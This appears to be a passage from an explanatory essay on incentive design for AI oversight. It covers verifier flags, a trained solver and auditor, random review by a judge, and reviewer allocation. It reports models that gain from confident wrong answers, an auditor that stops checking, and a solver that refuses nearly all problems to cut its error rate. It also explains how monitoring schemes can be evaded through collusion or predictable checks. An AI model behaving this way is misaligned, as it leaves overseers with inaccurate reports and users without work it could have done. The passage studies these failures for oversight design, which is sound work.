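Paying two verifiers whenever they agree does not give them a reason to check, because both can always say "valid". Zhao and colleagues therefore combine peer prediction with flags, which are harmless planted marks that a verifier sees only by checking. If two verifiers report the same flag, that is evidence that both checked, since two people who have not looked are unlikely to report the same one.

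Suppose that 10% of results contain a flag, that a check costs 1 and always finds any flag present, and that nobody cheats. The following illustrative payments give each verifier a reason to check if the other one checks.

| Payment to the first verifier | Second reports "no flag" | Second reports "flag" |
|---|---|---|
| **First reports "no flag"** | 2 | −28 |
| **First reports "flag"** | −2 | 2 |

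If both verifiers check and report honestly, they always agree, and each earns 2 − 1 = 1. A verifier who skips the check and always reports "no flag" earns 2 nine times in ten and loses 28 the tenth time, losing 1 on average. One who always reports "flag" loses 1.60 on average. A verifier who has checked also does best to report the result truthfully, because any other report would disagree with the other verifier's honest one.

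A working system also needs a third report, for a result that is really false. The usual peer-prediction formulas don't work well for this because they depend on how common each answer is, and successful deterrence makes false results very rare. However, the designer can set the rate of flags. Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist for two verifiers under fairly mild conditions, and that these payments still work if the rate of cheating is small but unknown. With more than two verifiers, each one's payment is averaged over comparisons with all the others.

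The proof assumes that the other verifiers are honest. In the example, two verifiers who agree never to check and always to report "no flag" each earn 2, twice as much as honest ones. Even without an agreement, a verifier who expects the other to be lazy does better by being lazy too. Comparing each verifier with many others helps, because one lazy verifier then has little effect on the average. With these payments, checking is still the better choice as long as fewer than about 59% of the others always report "no flag". The method can therefore keep a mostly honest group honest, but it can't get a group that has already stopped checking to start again. Zhao and colleagues design their payments to withstand a minority of verifiers who collude or act maliciously.

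### One model answers and another checks

Researchers train AI language models partly by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the outputs they want more of and penalises others. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this method to train two models together. The *solver* answers a question, and the *auditor* decides whether to send the answer to a more expensive review, such as a debate between models or a judgement by a person.

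The solver may gain from a bad answer because people sometimes rate a confident mistake above an admission of ignorance. Call this gain Ω. The solver receives r_A for an answer that passes review or escapes it, and r_M for one that fails. The auditor pays r_audit for each review, gains r_catch if the review finds a bad answer, and loses r_fp if the answer was good. In the mixed equilibrium,

**probability of a good answer = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)**

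**probability of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)**

The second formula is g/F, with Ω as the gain and r_A − r_M as the loss when caught. Subtracting the first formula from 1 gives the probability of a bad answer, (r_audit + r_fp)/(r_catch + r_fp), which has the form k/r. The numerator is what the auditor loses by reviewing a good answer, and the denominator is how much better off the auditor is reviewing a bad answer than a good one. Without a penalty for false alarms, the probability is r_audit/r_catch.

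For example, suppose the solver gains 0.2 from a bad answer and loses 2 if caught. The auditor then reviews 10% of answers. If the auditor loses 0.1 per review and gains 1 per catch, with no penalty for false alarms, 10% of answers are bad. A false-alarm penalty of 1 would raise that share to 55%, because the auditor would need to be fairly sure of an error before asking for a review.

As in the truck example, a heavier penalty on the solver reduces audits and leaves the share of bad answers unchanged. The people training the models would like good answers and no audits, but no fixed rewards make this an equilibrium as long as Ω is positive, because training starts to favour bad answers again once the auditor stops reviewing.

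Agarwal and colleagues address this by continually changing the rewards. The models change gradually during training rather than jumping to their best responses, so a trainer who notices the auditor checking less can raise its reward for catches before the solver has changed much. With fixed rewards, the models also may not settle at the mixed equilibrium and may instead circle around it, as the populations in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model did.

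### The programming experiments

To test this, Agarwal and colleagues used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for writing software, one as the solver and the other as the auditor. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor received the program and either wrote a single test meant to make it fail or submitted no test. The researchers had their own tests for every problem, so they knew which programs were correct.

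They first scored each outcome by how much they wanted it. A correct program that the auditor left alone scored 1, a wrong program that it caught 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected error −1. A separate algorithm then chose among eight sets of rewards for the two models, aiming to raise the average score. After each round of training, it measured the score on fresh problems and picked the next set, favouring those that had recently done well but still trying the others.

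The researchers compared this with three simpler methods. The first trained the solver alone, the second trained both models with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and the third used a more detailed set of fixed rewards. The table gives the share of all problems that the solver answered incorrectly, which Agarwal and colleagues call its hallucination rate. LiveCodeBench is a separate collection of programming-contest problems.

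| Method | 200 problems kept back from training | 400 LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 61.9% | 85.3% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% | – |
| Both trained, rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Both trained, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% | – |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% | 56.8% |

Changing the rewards reduced wrong answers by 52% compared with the best other method, and by 32% on LiveCodeBench compared with fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

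Most of this improvement came from declining to answer, not from writing better programs. When the researchers forced the final solver to attempt every problem, it failed on 58% of the held-out problems and 85% of those from LiveCodeBench, about the same as the other versions. Declining was still useful because the solver mostly declined problems it would have failed. When forced to try them, it failed on 86% of the held-out ones and 99% of those from LiveCodeBench.

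A solver can also lower its hallucination rate simply by refusing to answer. In another run, the researchers trained the solver alone and rewarded it 0.1 for each refusal. It learned to decline 97.5% of the problems, and its rate of wrong answers fell to 1%. The solver trained with changing rewards was much more useful, but it still declined too often on LiveCodeBench, where it did worse than the original model by the researchers' own scoring.

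The fixed detailed rewards produced what looks like the verifier's dilemma. Halfway through training, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct answers had become common, so checking was no longer worthwhile. But the solver was still wrong on about 60% of the problems kept out of training, so there were still many errors to find.

The rewards suggest another explanation. The auditor lost 1 for a false alarm, 0.15 for a test that missed an error, 2 for a badly written test, and nothing for staying silent about a wrong program. Under those rewards, an auditor that is not very good at writing tests may do best by staying silent, however many errors there are. The experiment shows that a fixed reward can lead an auditor to stop checking, but not that honest answers were the cause.

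Each method had only one main training run, so another run could have produced different figures. The problems also came with tests that determined whether a program was correct, and Agarwal and colleagues note that most tasks lack such clear feedback.

### Does a trained model respond to penalties?

The inspectee in the theory weighs the gain from a violation against the chance and size of the penalty, and can do so without ever having been caught. When Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something, however, they mean only that training makes the behaviour more likely.

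The solver that learned to decline almost everything shows how much this difference can matter. It earned 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for a refusal and nothing for a wrong program, so it should have attempted any problem that it had more than a 10% chance of solving. At the start of training, it was wrong on about 62% of the problems, so it was right on up to 38% and would have earned up to 0.38 per problem by attempting everything. By the end, it earned about 0.11. The reward changed its behaviour greatly, but led it to a policy that a calculating inspectee would have rejected.

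The training method probably explains this. It compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average reward. If the solver fails every time it attempts a hard problem, a refusal is the best answer in the group. Training on many such problems could teach the solver to refuse even problems it could have solved.

A penalty works through the same process, so it can teach a model only when the model receives it. If the auditor reviews 10 answers out of 10,000, at most 10 can lead to a penalty. Doubling the penalty and halving the number of reviews leaves the average effect unchanged in theory, but learning from five large penalties is likely to be less reliable than learning from ten smaller ones. Once training ends and the model stops learning, further penalties have no effect. A more capable model might also be able to reason about a penalty it is told about, as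 a company can, but these experiments did not test that.

They also did not vary the solver's penalty alone, as Rauhut did with human subjects. The eight sets of rewards differed in several ways and the algorithm kept switching between them, so it remains unclear whether a heavier penalty makes a solver more honest, makes its auditor check less, or does both. The changed solver scored 0.18 on average even when paired with the original, untrained auditor, compared with −0.05 for the two original models together. It had apparently learned to be more cautious in general, rather than to respond to its particular auditor.

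### Reviewing answers that the auditor passed

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues propose a form of random escalation to keep the auditor checking answers. A judge, such as a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither model can know which answers will be drawn, because the draw takes place after both have finished. If the judge finds an error that the auditor passed, both models can receive a penalty, so an auditor that flags nothing still takes a risk.

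Suppose the judge reviews every flagged answer and a random 10% of the rest. Among the answers it reviews, it recognises 90% of bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If the auditor flags 60% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, the judge reviews 64% of bad answers and 19% of good ones. The chance of a penalty is then about 57 percentage points higher for a bad answer than for a good one, so a penalty of 1.8 times the gain from cheating is enough to deter the solver. If the auditor never flags anything, random review can still deter the solver, but the difference falls to 8.5 points and the penalty has to be about 12 times the gain.

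The reviews also provide an unbiased estimate of how many unflagged answers the judge would reject, which differs from the number of bad answers because the judge makes mistakes too. At a review rate of 10%, each rejection of an unflagged answer counts as about ten in the estimate. Lower rates require fewer reviews, but the estimate then depends on very few cases. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme.

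The dilemma is less severe if a solver makes mistakes even when it tries to answer well. The theorem about verifiers assumed that honest work always passes the check. If it doesn't, honest mistakes always give the auditor something to find, as Truebit's planted errors do. Agarwal and colleagues show that a large enough reward for catches can then keep the auditor checking all the time, although this may cost more than it is worth. An auditor is therefore most likely to need planted errors when it checks a very reliable model.

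### Where to send the reviewers

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) apply the game to people, which avoids the question of how a model responds to incentives. They propose *Stackelberg security games*, in which a defender with too few guards announces a random schedule and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used such games to plan patrols.

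One proposed use of the inspection game is checking the human ratings that developers use to train models. A dishonest rater may be able to influence a model by corrupting 1–5% of the ratings, and can avoid checks that follow a predictable pattern. The second use is dividing reviewers among subjects such as medicine, law and programming before a model's release. The third is deciding which of several models to use for each task, since an attacker will look for tasks assigned to a weak one.

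Suppose a developer can review either medical or programming answers on a given day, and an undetected attack does harm of 90 in medicine or 30 in programming. As with the hospital records, the best schedule makes both targets equally attractive to an attacker. The developer should review medicine 75% of the time and programming 25%, so that an attack on either has an expected harm of 22.5.

This split is right against an attacker who looks for the weakest point, but accidents happen regardless of where review is weakest. If the model makes ten times as many harmful mistakes in programming as in medicine, and reviews catch them equally well in both, the expected harm from accidents is 300 in programming for every 90 in medicine. A developer concerned only with accidents should send every reviewer to programming. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attacker can also represent the worst possible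 failure. That assumption is cautious, but it may put reviewers in the wrong place if most failures are ordinary mistakes.

The paper is a proposal without experiments, and it lists several obstacles. A developer would have to estimate how much harm each corrupted rating does, and raters might collude. Unlike an airport with a known number of terminals to guard, a language model has an open-ended range of tasks and may fail in ways nobody has thought to put on the schedule.
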